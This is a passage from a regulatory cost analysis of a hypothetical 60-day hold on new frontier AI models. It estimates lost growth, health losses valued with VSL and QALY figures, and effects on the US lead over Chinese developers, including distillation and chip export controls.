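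The growth estimates differ widely in the share of the gain that depends on the newest models. Anthropic's 1.8 points is the estimated gain if the economy gradually adopts the models of late 2025. Those models are already on the market, so a hold on new ones would not delay them. On a strict reading, the share is therefore zero, and the $95 billion loss in the table disappears. Acemoglu's estimate also rests mainly on the slow adoption of known abilities. In economic models of explosive growth, by contrast, almost all the gain comes from systems that do not exist yet, so the share is close to one.

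Correcting for this share therefore lowers the small estimates most in percentage terms and increases the ratio between the large and small estimates. Suppose the newest models are needed for 10 percent of the growth Acemoglu estimates and 50 percent of the growth Goldman estimates, and suppose 20 of the 60 days would have passed anyway. The annual loss based on Acemoglu's estimate falls from $3.7 billion to about $250 million. The loss based on Goldman's, after the conversion to total factor productivity, falls from $47 billion to $16 billion. With both corrections, the Goldman figure goes from about 13 times the Acemoglu figure to more than 60 times.

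The share is unlikely to be zero. Some firms do not use AI because today's models make too many mistakes, and they may start when a more reliable model comes out. Competition from a new model can also lower the price of an old one.

Developers' usage records could help an agency estimate the share. If customers move 80 percent of their use to a new model within a month, having the newest model matters to them. If most still use an older one after six months, a two-month wait does them little harm. The records would not be conclusive, because people may switch to a new model even if it is only slightly better.

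### Constant and growing lags

The formula also assumes that the delay stays at 60 days. Whether it does depends on what the developer may do during the hold.

Under the example rule, a developer can train its next model while the finished one waits, so each model reaches the public 60 days late and the delay does not accumulate. If the rule ended, users would catch up within two months.

If a rule stopped work on the next model until the hold ended, the lag would grow with each generation. Each of the ten developers releases a model about every 182 days. The hold would lengthen that cycle to 242 days, so each developer would release about 15 models in ten years instead of 20. The table shows the difference if AI adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth and all of that growth depends on the newest models.

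| After | Lag if work continues | Yearly loss | Lag if work stops | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 days | $5.3 billion | 90 days | $7.9 billion |
| 5 years | 60 days | $5.3 billion | 1.2 years | $40 billion |
| 10 years | 60 days | $5.3 billion | 2.5 years | $79 billion |

Before discounting, a hold that stops work costs about seven and a half times as much over the ten years as one that doesn't. Which cost applies could depend on a single phrase in the rule, such as one specifying whether "development" may continue during the hold.

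The growing lag in the table is an extreme case, because researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is on hold, then use them to make up some of the lost time when training resumes. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, gives this as one reason not to block training. The other is that a developer would submit fewer early versions of a model for testing if testing each one stopped work on the next.

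### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it would postpone training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay offers a real-world test of how much catching up to expect. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior fits human intentions. No specific incident led to the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

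The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Even so, three days is far less than 42. The company continues its research during the wait, so most of the progress continues too.

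If the economy's gains from AI were delayed by the same two to three days, the loss at CBO's growth rate would be $180 million to $260 million a year. A 42-day delay would cost $3.7 billion. The comparison is rough because dangerous capabilities and useful products do not arrive on the same schedule. Users waiting for this model might also get it six weeks late, even if later models were released on time.

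Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei may extend the delay if safety and security have not improved enough by January. The cost of a delay that depends on meeting a condition is harder to estimate than the cost of a fixed delay, and an agency would need to estimate how often developers would miss the deadline.

A national analysis would leave out part of what a delay costs the developer. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI, which delayed its own training in September, have both acknowledged that slowing down hurts them competitively. If customers move from one American developer to the other, most of that loss is a transfer between companies.

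### A wait before AI helps build its successor

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that announced the delay, also proposed principles for federal legislation. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version.

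The wait Amodei proposes is nearly the reverse of the hold in the example rule. His proposal would slow future progress, because a developer could sell a new model at once but could not use it for capabilities research. The example rule would let the developer use the model for research at once but not sell it, which would delay the public's access to progress already made.

AI Futures has modeled Amodei's version too. Lifland reports that a 60 to 90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures assume the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, and Lifland describes them as highly uncertain.

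The lag grows, but far less than it would if the wait stopped work completely. Gould and Bostock (2026) explain why in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the same group's model. During the wait, researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one. This slows their work a little, so the next model arrives slightly late and starts helping them late, and these small delays add up. By the time AI far surpasses people at everything, a 60-day wait has caused a delay of 126 days, and a 14-day wait a delay of 37 days.

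At any given growth rate, a lag of 3.5 to 5 months costs 1.8 to 2.5 times as much per year as a 60-day lag. But the extra cost exists only if AI is speeding up research. In Acemoglu's calculation, a research lab's choice of model makes little difference, so delaying the use of new models in research would cost almost nothing over ten years.

Other designs would delay progress more. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes a lag, which would let companies use only models at least a set number of months old for research, and a freeze, which would ban research use of any model above a fixed level of ability. elifland and romeo slightly prefer a cap on the share of computing power that a company spends on capabilities research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay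 an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year.

By the formula, a year's delay costs $32 billion a year at CBO's growth rate and $480 billion at Goldman's. A cap would offset some of that cost immediately, because the computing power would have to be used for something else. In an example by Larsen and Dean, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 percent. Customers would get cheaper or faster service from current models but wait longer for better ones, and an agency would have to subtract the benefit of the better service from the cost of the wait.

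### Choosing among the estimates

The published growth figures measure different kinds of productivity over different periods, and some concern models already on sale, so an agency should not simply average them. It should first convert them to total factor productivity and then estimate how much of the growth in each figure a hold could delay.

An agency also has to choose a baseline growth forecast. AEI contrasts CBO's forecast of 1.8 percent a year with the administration's 3.0 percent. If the agency used the administration's forecast and attributed the whole difference to AI, the hold would appear to cost another $63 billion a year. But much of the difference is unrelated to AI, because the administration also expects gains from its other policies. Lawder and Cowan report that officials predicted growth of 3 to 4 percent for 2026, partly because of investment in factories and AI data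 centers. Building data centers raises GDP even if the AI models they run don't raise productivity.

The 2003 Circular requires a formal analysis of uncertainty, which suits this problem. The scenarios below show how that analysis might look. Each assumes the hold adds 40 days, and the probabilities are invented.

| Scenario | Growth due to AI | Share that needs the newest models | Yearly cost of the holds | Probability |
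|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 0.1 points | 10 percent | $0.35 billion | 40 percent |
| Moderate gains | 0.5 points | 30 percent | $5.3 billion | 40 percent |
| Fast gains | 1 point | 60 percent | $21 billion | 18 percent |
| Explosive growth | 10 points | 90 percent | $316 billion | 2 percent |

The median cost is $5.3 billion a year, but the mean is about $12 billion, half of which comes from the explosive scenario. If the agency raised the probability of that scenario from 2 to 5 percent and lowered the probability of moderate gains by the same amount, the mean would rise to about $22 billion and the median would stay the same. Many people at AI companies would put the probability of the explosive scenario above 5 percent. If the agency published only the mean, that figure would largely reflect its opinion about how likely explosive growth is.

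It should therefore report the median, the mean with and without explosive growth, and the cost in each scenario. Readers who disagree with the probabilities could then substitute their own. Even the cheapest scenario costs $350 million a year. That is about the top of the range implied by the drug-delay studies and almost twice $183 million, the high estimate for the rule's other duties under the most generous baseline.

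The agency should also use the same scenarios when it estimates the rule's benefits. AI that raised growth by 10 percentage points a year would probably be capable of much more serious harm than AI that raised it by 0.1 points. If the analysis combined the costs of a hold in the explosive scenario with the risks of slow adoption, the costs of almost any hold would appear to exceed its benefits. The opposite combination would make almost any hold appear justified.

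## A 60-day hold on new models: the cost in health

Measures of output such as GDP leave out most of the value of a longer life. If a better diagnosis gives a retired teacher ten more years, GDP hardly changes, though the teacher would give up a great deal for those years. An agency calculating the cost of the example rule's 60-day hold would therefore have to estimate the health losses separately.

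Companies commenting on such a rule would probably cite a study that Microsoft published in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and announced under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It tested the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which directs a language model to ask questions, order tests and revise its diagnosis as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and 22 percent without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians 47 percent.

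### From a test score to a number of deaths

Suppose 100,000 Americans a year have a disease as hard to diagnose as those in the journal, and one in 47 additional correct diagnoses saves a life. Both of these numbers are invented. The study's gap of 47 percentage points would then mean 47,000 more correct diagnoses a year, and AI would avert 1,000 deaths.

The 47 points may also be a poor guide to real care. The cases were simulations, and Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not with the teams of specialists who usually treat such patients. All the journal cases involved a real and difficult disease, so they cannot show how often the system would mistake a minor complaint, such as a headache, for something serious. The study did not measure whether any patient would have lived longer. Microsoft plans a hospital study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston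 but, according to EconoTimes, has given no start date.

Other studies from 2026 show the same gap between diagnosis and care. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a test of 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models got the final diagnosis right more than 90 percent of the time but did poorly at listing possible diseases early on, when a doctor has to decide what to rule out. Another paper in *Science* led to headlines about AI outperforming emergency doctors. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the models had offered second opinions but not managed patients.

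### The value of a statistical life

An agency converts its estimate of deaths into dollars using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is based on what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. Suppose 10,000 workers each accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death a year for an extra $1,410 a year in pay. On average, the extra risk kills one of them each year, and together they receive $14.1 million, which is the VSL.

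VSL = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death = $1,410 ÷ 0.0001 = $14.1 million

Wage studies estimate the extra pay for dangerous work by comparing similar workers in jobs with different risks. Workers may misjudge those risks, and those who choose dangerous jobs may mind danger less than most people do. Survey studies ask people what they would pay for something like a safer car. Respondents don't actually have to pay, and they often offer nearly as much for a small cut in risk as for one ten times larger.

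The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of a statistical life (VSL) of $14.1 million, with a range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). HHS started from a review of wage and survey studies that put the VSL between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, with a midpoint of $9.0 million. Inflation and growth in real earnings since then added about 55 percent, which gives $14.0 million for 2025. One more year of expected earnings growth, at 1.117 percent, brings it to $14.1 million. HHS (2021) explains the income adjustment, which assumes that people spend more on safety as they grow richer.

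The Transportation Department uses nearly the same figure. Its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now lists $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The two departments drew on overlapping wage research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be.

Agencies normally use one value for people of all ages. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew 2024 guidance that had doubled the value for children, partly because it gave the appearance of "improperly inflating benefits". The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency has gone further and stopped putting a dollar value on some health effects of air pollution.

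### Life years and QALYs

The VSL is the same whether the patient would have lived another 50 years or another five months. To value each year of life instead, HHS divides the VSL by the remaining life expectancy of an average 40-year-old, which is 40.7 years, or 23.1 when discounted at 3 percent.

Value per life year = $14.1 million ÷ 23.1 = about $611,000

At a 7 percent discount rate, only 13.7 discounted years remain, so each is worth about $1.03 million. Both this value and $611,000 are far above the $100,000 per life year used in the drug studies. At $611,000 per life year, the loss that Budish and colleagues attributed to missing cancer research would rise from $89 billion to more than $500 billion.

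A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) also accounts for illness. A year in perfect health counts as one, and a year with a serious illness counts as less. By Kearsley's calculation, a 40-year-old can expect 33.6 QALYs, or 19.5 after discounting at 3 percent, which makes each one worth about $726,000. An agency could use this value for nonfatal effects, such as pain that ends sooner because a doctor finds the cause.

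The 2003 Circular leaves agencies some choice. An agency that puts dollar values on deaths should consider showing its results by both VSL and life years. It should not lower the VSL for older people, and if it counts life years, it should give each of theirs a higher value. QALYs are mostly used in cost-effectiveness analysis, which the Circular also calls for when a rule is mainly about health or safety. This method compares rules by their cost per unit of health gained, so the agency doesn't have to put a dollar value on health.

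Disability-rights groups object that QALYs value some lives less than others. Suppose a year with a spinal injury has a weight of 0.6. A treatment that adds one such year is worth $436,000, while a treatment that adds a year in perfect health is worth $726,000, even if both patients want to live just as much. In 1992 HHS rejected Oregon's plan to ration Medicaid services because the plan relied partly on surveys that undervalued life with a disability.

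The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars HHS from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what Medicare covers or pays for. It also bars a federally backed research institute from using one to judge which care is cost-effective. Neither ban covers regulatory analysis. Disability law might apply to federal use of QALYs, depending on how directly it harms people with disabilities. Estimating the cost of an AI rule doesn't deny anyone treatment, so the legal risk looks small. The moral objection to QALYs remains, but an agency can mostly avoid it by reporting deaths and unweighted life years.

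### From a released model to a patient

A hold on a model costs lives only if patients would have benefited from that model sooner. The calculation is:

Deaths due to the hold = deaths AI would avert per year × share that needs the newest models × days of delay for patients ÷ 365

The share of the health benefits that depends on the newest models may be low. When Microsoft first described MAI-DxO in mid-2025, the system ran on o3, which OpenAI had released that April, and solved about 82 percent of the journal cases. A 60-day hold on o3 would have made little difference to patients, who are still waiting for the hospital study.

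Some of the best evidence for medical AI comes from systems that the example rule would not cover. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 percent more cancers than those who did not. Final results in January 2026 showed 12 percent fewer cancers appearing between screenings, though that difference could be due to chance. The software was a specialized image reader that needed far less computing power than a frontier model. The trial began in 2021, so hospitals that wanted the full results had to wait almost five years.

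In a 2025 study closer to the example rule, OpenAI and Penda Health gave some clinicians at 15 Penda clinics in Nairobi an assistant that warned them of possible mistakes. Across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their patients did not report significantly better health. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which had been public for more than half a year when the study started.

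People can also consult a chatbot on the day of its release, with no hospital or regulator in between. A hold would most obviously delay a benefit from this direct use, but that benefit is uncertain. In a randomized study by Oxford researchers, published in 2026, three older models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95 percent of test scenarios. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, no better than people who used their usual sources. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or missed the right suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, so delaying them could matter more.

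Drug discovery is the slowest way for AI to improve health. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, that acts on that target. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on placebo. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI-designed drugs can help patients, but the groups were small and larger trials are still needed. Insilico took about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate drug, and more than three years after that to get the trial results.

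### Pricing 1,000 deaths a year

If AI would avert 1,000 deaths a year and the hold delays it by 60 days for every patient, about 164 of those deaths would not be averted. At $14.1 million per death, the hold would cost $2.3 billion, with a range of $1.1 billion to $3.5 billion using the low and high HHS values.

The $2.3 billion is a one-time loss if the number of deaths AI averts rises once, to 1,000 a year, and stays there. Spread over ten years at a 3 percent discount rate, the loss is about $270 million a year. If each year's new models instead averted 1,000 more deaths a year than the previous year's, the hold would result in 164 additional deaths every year.

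To prevent 1,000 deaths a year, AI would have to prevent 0.3 percent of the 371,000 annual American deaths attributed to misdiagnosis in a well-known estimate from a team led by the neurologist David Newman-Toker. A 2020 analysis of hospital records found only about 22,000 preventable hospital deaths a year from medical errors of all kinds, and AI would have to prevent 4.5 percent of those. Most of the patients who died in the hospital study had less than three months to live anyway, so the choice between VSL and life years matters a lot. If the 164 patients would each have lived another ten years, counting life years lowers the loss from $2.3 billion to about $860 million.

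The time spent on medical clearance can reduce the loss to zero, but only if it overlaps with the hold. Suppose a company needs a year to get a diagnostic product through the FDA. If the AI developer gives the company the finished model during the hold, the company can apply on the same day as it would have without the rule, and patients lose nothing. If the company gets the model only on public release, the year starts and ends 60 days late, and the whole loss remains. An agency could save many of the 164 lives in the example by letting medical companies begin their tests during the hold. Under a 2016 law, certain programs that advise doctors and let them check the reasoning can skip FDA review.

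| Case | Delay for patients | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of clearance starts on time, during the hold | None | 0 | $0 |
| 20 days would have passed anyway, and 30 percent of the benefit needs the newest models | 40 days | 33 | $0.46 billion |
| All patients wait for the full hold | 60 days | 164 | $2.3 billion |
| A wait also slows AI research | 126 days | 345 | $4.9 billion |
| Work on the next model stops during every hold for ten years | 2.5 years | 2,500 | $35 billion |

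The last two cases describe stricter rules than the example rule. Gould and Bostock estimate 126 days for a rule that makes a new model wait before it may help with AI research. The 2.5 years are the lag after ten years of holds that block training, so the $35 billion applies to a life-saving model that would otherwise have arrived in the tenth year. A hold that directly slows medical research has a similar effect, because a drug candidate found late enters its trials late and no later step makes up the time.

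### Later lives and double counting

The 2003 Circular tells agencies to discount future health effects at the same rates as money. Suppose the hold delays the discovery of a drug, and the 164 deaths occur in 2035 as a result. HHS expects the VSL to reach $15.6 million by then, so the loss in that year is about $2.6 billion. Its present value is $2.0 billion at 3 percent and $1.4 billion at 7 percent.

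If an agency discounted money but not lives, almost any health program would look better if the agency delayed it, because the money would earn interest in the meantime and could later save more people, each counting as much as a person saved today. This is a reason to count a life in 2035 for less than a life today, though some people find that wrong.

The health estimate also overlaps with the estimate of lost output, because the VSL already reflects people's future income. The overlap is small here. If half of the 164 people would have returned to work and each produced $200,000 a year, they would add about $16 million a year to output. An agency could subtract that sum or just mention it.

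Overlap with the surplus estimate is a bigger problem. If patients would pay $500 a year for an AI doctor because it lowers their risk of dying, that $500 is the value of the lower risk. Adding the value of the deaths avoided to the surplus would count the same benefit twice, and the error could be as large as the whole health estimate. The safest course is to leave medical uses out of the surplus calculation and count them only in the health estimate.

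### Could delay cost as many lives as disease?

Some writers expect AI to do far more than prevent 1,000 deaths a year. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm opposed SB 1047, wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any slowdown in AI "will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because without superintelligence everyone alive today will eventually die of age or disease. If only people already alive count, going ahead is often the better choice in his models, even when the chance of catastrophe is high. In related work, the Stanford economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that people who would accept very little risk of extinction in return for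 higher incomes might accept much more if AI also greatly lengthened their lives.

About 2.8 million Americans die of disease each year. If a new model could prevent all of those deaths from the day of its release, a 60-day hold would result in 460,000 preventable deaths. At the HHS value of a statistical life (VSL), that loss comes to $6.5 trillion, about a fifth of annual national output. The VSL is derived from small risks of death, and this calculation applies it far outside that range. At the same value, a full year of disease deaths comes to $39 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year.

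The less plausible assumption is that a release would end disease at once, since even optimists expect that to take years. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten, with clinical trials and slow experiments limiting the speed. A 60-day hold would make a cure that takes ten years of work 60 days late only if it delayed that work, and developers could do most of the work with models they already have.

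Anyone who counts benefits on this scale also has to count comparable risks. A hold that caused 460,000 American deaths would still save lives on balance if it took more than about 0.14 percentage points off the chance of an event that kills everyone in the country. Including future generations strengthens the case for caution. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that, on a utilitarian view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

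In his 2026 paper, the best course under many assumptions is to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, although he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

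## Losing ground to China: can it be given a dollar value?

A hold on American models would also give Chinese developers two months to catch up. Opponents of AI rules often warn that regulation will let China take the lead, and Executive Order 12866 lists competitiveness among the effects an agency should assess. But losing the lead could involve several kinds of loss, which the 2003 Circular treats differently.

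| What the United States might lose | Treatment in the analysis | Outside the main count |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' profits | A cost if a foreign rival gains the customer, a transfer if an American one does | Profits that belong to foreign shareholders |
| Better products for users | A cost, mostly included already in the surplus lost to the hold | Users in other countries |
| Jobs and investment | A cost only for time out of work, moving expenses and lower returns | Jobs at foreign offices |
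| Military or political advantage | An effect to describe in words, with physical units where possible | Effects on allies |

Job losses count for much less in a regulatory analysis than in a headline, because laid-off workers who find similar jobs lose pay only while they are unemployed. Suppose developers lose sales to China and lay off 1,000 people who earn $200,000 a year. If they all find similar work within six months, the one-time cost is at most $100 million. Similarly, an American fund that moves $1 billion from a developer in San Francisco to one in Paris still collects a return, so Americans lose mainly any difference between the two returns.

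Good Chinese models increase the profits American developers lose during a 60-day hold but reduce the losses to American users. A programmer who can switch to a Chinese model loses less than one who must keep using last year's American model. An agency would therefore overstate the total loss if it assumed strong Chinese competition when estimating developers' lost profits but weak substitutes when estimating users' lost surplus.

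### Estimating lost profits

Profits are the easiest of these losses to put in dollars:

Profit lost per year = revenue × share lost to foreign rivals × profit on each extra dollar of sales

Suppose the ten developers under the example rule together earn $200 billion a year from covered models, $120 billion of it from American customers. Suppose also that customers who would consider a Chinese model provide a tenth of the $200 billion, and that the hold leads one in ten of them to switch. The developers then lose 1 percent of their revenue, or $2 billion a year. If they keep 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, as in the earlier examples, the cost is $800 million a year. If foreigners own a fifth of the developers' shares, a strict reading of the domestic count would lower the cost to $640 million.

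All these inputs are assumptions, and the share of customers who switch is the weakest. One episode suggests this share could be small. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek's app soon topped the download chart in Apple's American app store, yet OpenAI's revenue more than tripled that year. Revenue might have grown faster without R1, but the market was expanding so quickly that any loss is hard to see.

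Share prices are no better a guide. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day after DeepSeek's R1 came out, and had regained it by the summer. An analyst who used that day's price drop to value American leadership would have produced a very large estimate that the recovery soon undermined.

### If Chinese models have to wait too

The result changes if the rule also applies to foreign models sold in the United States. A Chinese developer would then have to wait 60 days before serving American customers, so the hold would give it no advantage in that market. American developers would still lose customers abroad, where the rule could not apply to their rivals.

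| Share of revenue lost where rivals do not wait | Only American developers wait | Foreign models sold in the United States wait too |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $80 million | $32 million |
| 1 percent | $800 million | $320 million |
| 5 percent | $4 billion | $1.6 billion |

Equal treatment is harder to enforce when the developer publishes its model's weights, as many Chinese companies do. An American startup can download the weights from a foreign website on the day of release. The agency could regulate American cloud companies that run the model for others, but it could not easily regulate a company that runs a copy on its own machines.

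Open weights also reduce the loss in the column where only American developers wait. If a customer leaves OpenAI for a Chinese open model that an American cloud company runs, part of OpenAI's lost profit goes to the cloud company and counts as a transfer. If cloud companies earned a quarter of the $480 million lost in the American market, the total loss would fall from $800 million to $680 million.

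Making everyone wait would protect developers partly by harming their customers, because Americans would also have to wait 60 days for new Chinese models. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies should also consider whether a rule would act as a barrier to imports. A hold on all models would be easier to defend on that ground than one on Chinese models alone.

### How large the lead is

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap between Chinese models and their competitors at up to nine months. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures compare released models, so they do not measure the gap between the two countries' unreleased models.

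A full 60-day delay would remove about 22 percent of a nine-month lead, 28 percent of a seven-month lead and half of a four-month lead. If 20 of the 60 days would have passed anyway, the lead shrinks by 1.3 months instead of two, and this loss does not grow from year to year. A delay that slowed AI research would reduce the lead by more, since Gould and Bostock's estimate of 126 days is over half of a seven-month lead.

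The effect on sales depends on how far ahead American developers are before a hold. With a seven-month lead, they would still sell the best public models afterward. Customers who want the best would have no reason to leave, and those who choose on price might have bought a Chinese model anyway. With a lead of under two months, a Chinese model could be the best on the market for several weeks, and many more customers might switch. An agency should therefore estimate the loss for leads of several lengths, since an average could hide this jump in lost sales.

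Access to computing power may affect the gap with China more than a hold would. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. If each model were still as advanced on its release day as it would have been under the old schedule, Moonshot would fall back another three months on average, which is more than it would gain from a 60-day hold.

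That forecast comes from unnamed people, covers one company and assumes a complete cutoff. Chinese developers are also finding ways to use less computing. In November 2026, Z.AI, another Chinese company, released a model built on an existing one with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large, according to The Business Times.

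The US lead also depends on where researchers work. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, found that 47 percent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there, while 42 percent worked in the United States. An immigration policy that sent home a fraction of the China-educated researchers in the United States could plausibly shrink the lead more than a two-month wait would, though nobody has a reliable way to convert a loss of researchers into months of lead.

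### When rivals copy released models

A hold might not help Chinese developers if they depend on distilling American models. To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer cannot do this until the public can use the stronger model, so a hold also delays the copy.

Suppose a Chinese model would normally appear seven months after the American model it competes with. The table shows what a two-month hold does, depending on how much of the Chinese developer's work has to wait for the American release.

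| Share of the rival's work that must wait | Lead between public releases | Time from the finished American model to its rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 7 months |
| Half | 6 months | 8 months |
| All | 7 months | 9 months |

The last column matters for national security. If the Pentagon and the developer can use a finished model during the hold, they have up to two extra months before China has an equivalent. The public lead shrinks by up to two months, or stays the same if China is only copying.

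There is good evidence that copying has helped Chinese models catch up, but not of how much it has helped. Reuters reported in November 2026 that an unnamed US official considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors. Better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November, according to The Business Times. The new chip restrictions could push the release into 2027.

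Some developers can switch to copying another company's models when they lose access to one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, reports that Moonshot has started distilling models from Google and Meta since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. A hold on every covered developer would make switching harder, because all the newest American models would be unavailable for the same length of time. But Chinese companies could use the delay to copy older models more thoroughly, and a customer with early access to a new model might leak its answers.

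The commercial argument against a hold is strongest for customers who rarely change suppliers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) suggests that Chinese delays give OpenAI, Google and Anthropic more time to keep professional customers. American delays could give Chinese companies the same advantage. A bank that builds its software around one company's model may stay for years, and if enough programmers build on Chinese models, their formats and tools could become the standard. An estimate based on one year's lost sales would therefore miss most of the cost to American companies.

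A hold could cause such lasting losses, but only if it changed which supplier a customer chose. A bank that takes six months to approve new software is unlikely to choose a different supplier because of a two-month delay, especially if it knows the release date in advance. A startup that uses whichever model is best that week is more likely to switch, but also more likely to switch back.

### What the chip rules offer as a precedent

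The Commerce Department has faced the same question in its own rules. Its export-control agency, BIS, limits sales of advanced chips to keep them from China, at some cost to American companies. Executive Order 12866 exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on exporting civilian goods, so BIS must consider costs and benefits. BIS (2025) stated in a November 2025 export rule that it had examined the rule's impact as the order requires. The 2025 ten-for-one order exempts national security rules from its cost offsets.

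In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. It also describes possible gains in healthcare and education. It does not put a dollar value on the security risks to show that the controls are worthwhile. BIS cited technological leadership as a reason to give companies until May 2025 to comply.

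The government did set limits in physical units. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a cap of 50,000 advanced chips each for many countries that are not among the closest US allies. A country could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. The cap shows how much computing power officials would let a country buy, but not what they thought the resulting security was worth.

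Opponents also appealed to US leadership. An Nvidia executive quoted by TechTarget accused the administration of undermining that leadership and said the rule would do nothing for security. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* warned that the limits would hold back computing in middle-tier countries, including for uses well beyond AI. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described a conflict between American companies' need to expand overseas and the risk that each new data center there is another place from which chips could reach China. Without a common unit for leadership, the loss that opponents predict cannot be subtracted from the gain that supporters claim.

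The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Federal Register (2025) lists the planned repeal as "Other Significant", a category below economically significant. Nvidia alone sold about $115 billion of data-center products in the year to January 2025, so a 0.1 percent change in those sales would have exceeded the $100 million threshold for the higher category. The lower category probably makes sense only if the repeal is compared with a baseline in which nobody enforced the rule.

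BIS replaced most of it on November 19, 2026, with a rule on remote access. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in other countries instead of importing them. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Data centers already above that limit have 90 days to get a license.

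The public statements supporting this rule give no dollar figure either. In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes closing a way around existing controls while promoting American technology abroad. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, says in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will help protect America's lead. Because BIS issued it as an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) notes that agencies usually reserve this shortcut for cases where waiting would do harm. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to submit their own estimates.

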